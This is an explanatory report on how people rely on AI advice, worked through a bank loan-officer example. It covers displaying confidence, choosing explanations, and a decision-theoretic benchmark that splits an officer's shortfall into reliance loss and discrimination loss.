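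Requiring a first answer can lower accuracy even when it reduces over-reliance. Suppose the requirement halves the number of times the loan officer switches to wrong advice, from four to two, but also reduces his switches to right advice from 12 to nine. His accuracy falls from 78 to 77 per cent, but a researcher who reported only the drop in over-reliance would call the requirement a success.

If the bank's real screen shows the advice immediately, a two-step experiment may also misjudge how officers will behave at work. The bank can check this by adding a group that sees the file and the advice together. It can't calculate switching or resistance for these officers, but it can compare their final accuracy with the two-step group's on the same files, especially those where the system is wrong.

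Delaying the advice without asking the officer for an answer first is a compromise. It gives him time to form a view without recording an answer that he might then defend. However, he may just wait for the advice, and the delay applies to easy files as well as hard ones. A 30-second delay on each of 200 files adds an hour and 40 minutes. Delaying the advice only on files where the system's record is poor would take less time.

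#### Showing how sure the system is

Displaying a system's confidence may change how often people follow its advice without helping them decide when to follow it. Cau and Spano (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions*, had 288 people decide on eight loan requests. When the system displayed high confidence, people followed it more and found the task less demanding. Whether that is good depends on whether the confidence is justified. If the system displays "90 per cent sure" on 50 requests, it should be right on about 45 of them. If it displays equally high confidence when it is wrong, people will accept its mistakes more readily and with less thought.

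Accurate confidence figures may not help either, if they are low only for cases that people also find difficult. The officer then learns that the system is unsure only when his own judgment is no better. Cau and Spano describe an earlier experiment in which people predicting incomes trusted the AI more when its confidence was high, but there was no evidence that their predictions became more accurate. To find out whether showing the figures is useful, the bank should look at the files where the officer and the system disagree, and check whether the system's confidence is lower on those it gets wrong.

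#### Choosing an explanation

Cau and Spano also compared four kinds of explanation. Counterfactuals improved people's accuracy, while feature importance didn't. Much of the improvement came from people following the system more when it was right, and they found counterfactuals less understandable. But this is one experiment with eight loan requests, and Haag's pooled estimate for counterfactuals is close to zero.

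Several newer studies suggest that explanations mainly make people more likely to follow advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people overrode wrong advice in 37.7 per cent of cases with explanations and 40.0 per cent without them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper notes that the gain in appropriate reliance isn't evidence that people had become better at telling right advice from wrong. In the same experiment, splitting the system's advice into parts instead of giving one overall recommendation measurably reduced how often people overrode wrong advice.

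*In Search of Verifiability* (2023) similarly notes that, in earlier work, explanations rarely enabled people to outperform the AI system alone. Explanations that people can check are the most likely exceptions. For example, the loan officer can compare a statement that the system relied on an income of $3,200 a month with the applicant's payslips, but he has nothing to compare with a statement that income contributed three points to her risk.

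*Adjust for Trust* (2025) proposes showing supporting explanations for a system's answer only when the person's trust is low. The idea is that sceptics will read an explanation critically, while it would only make people who already trust the system more compliant. The hypothesis is sensible, but the system would have to estimate people's trust as they work, and a sceptic who is right to doubt an answer would still get an argument for accepting it.

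Different readers also want different amounts of detail. Maathuis and colleagues (2026), in *Designing effective explainable AI*, showed designs for AI explanations in business lending and insurance fraud to people who do this work and to others with an interest in it, such as compliance officers and developers. The decision-makers preferred short visual explanations, such as a few rules or a chart comparing the case with similar ones, while the others often preferred fuller technical accounts. The sample was small, and the researchers collected opinions, not decisions. Still, a bank could reasonably give its loan officers the short version and keep the full one for the compliance department, then test whether the short version leaves out anything the officers need to catch an error.

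### How well could anyone have done?

We can't tell whether the loan officer's correct resistance of 60 per cent is poor without knowing how much better he could have done with the information he had. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) compares real people with an ideal user who sees the same file and the same advice, knows how reliable the person and the AI each are on each type of case, and always makes the best choice.

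Suppose that the 30 files on which the officer and the system disagree fall into two types.

| Type of file | Files | System right | Officer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borrower with a long credit history | 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Borrower with a short credit history | 10 | 2 | 8 |

The benchmark is the score of an ideal user, who follows the system on long histories and the officer's first answer on short ones, and gets 60 + 18 + 8 = 86 files right. The baseline is the score from always following whichever of the two is better overall, which here is the system, with 80. Combining them can therefore add at most six correct files.

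Even the ideal user has a correct switching rate of 18 ÷ 20 = 90 per cent and a correct resistance rate of 8 ÷ 10 = 80 per cent, because nothing in the files identifies the four exceptions. This is the main objection to judging each decision by its outcome, since someone who follows advice that is right nine times in ten has decided well even when the advice proves wrong.

The method also separates two reasons for the officer's shortfall. He follows the system on 16 of the 30 files, while the ideal user follows it on 20, so he under-relies on it. An ideal user who could follow it only 16 times would choose 16 of the long histories, and would on average get

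60 + (16 × 0.9) + (4 × 0.1) + 8 = 82.8

files right. The officer therefore loses 86 − 82.8 = 3.2 points by following the system too seldom, which Guo and colleagues call reliance loss. He loses another 82.8 − 78 = 4.8 points by following it on the wrong files, which they call discrimination loss. (They divide both by the six points available, so that they can compare studies.) A reminder that the system is usually right would address only the smaller problem. A note that it does badly on short credit histories would address the larger one.

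The calculation can weight mistakes by how bad they are instead of counting right answers. If a bad loan costs the bank ten times as much as turning down a good one, an officer who refuses doubtful applicants may be acting sensibly even though this lowers his accuracy.

#### What an explanation could add

Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025), in *Explanations are a Means to an End*, apply the same reasoning to explanations. They prove that an explanation is no use to an ideal user who already has the inputs and the prediction, because it is calculated from those two things and so adds no information about the case.

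The proof assumes an ideal user who understands perfectly how every combination of inputs and predictions relates to the outcome. A real loan officer doesn't, so an explanation can still help him notice something in the file that he would have missed or given too little weight. According to the proof, though, it can't supply new facts about the borrower.

The paper recommends estimating three quantities. The first is how much an ideal user would gain from the information about each case, compared with treating every case alike. If that gain is tiny, no explanation can help much and there is little point in testing one. The second is how much of this gain people's existing decisions miss. The third is an explanation's effect in an experiment. In the loan example, there is a gap of eight percentage points between the accuracy of the officer with the system's advice and that of the ideal user.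 If an explanation raises the officer's accuracy from 78 to 80 per cent, it closes two points of that gap.

Guo and colleagues illustrate the first step with doctors who use chest X-rays and a model's prediction to decide whether to order a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and doing nothing scores 0.5. An ideal user who looked at each patient's information would score about 0.12 more, or roughly a quarter more, than one who made the same decision for everyone, so there was room for an explanation to help. They compared four types of explanation. Those that showed a similar patient contained more information about the disease by themselves than those that highlighted important features, but all four contained far less than the patient's full record.

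The benchmark can be too high if the data describe each case in great detail. If the bank described its 30 disputed files in enough detail, each would be unique, and software could memorise who had been right on each one. The benchmark would then rise to 90 files out of 100, which nobody could reproduce with new borrowers. Guo and colleagues guard against this by grouping similar cases and checking the benchmark on cases they had set aside.

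The benchmark can also be too low, because an officer who phones an applicant's employer might do better than the supposed ideal. The bank can record what officers learn this way, or limit the test to what is in the file and accept that it measures only part of their work.
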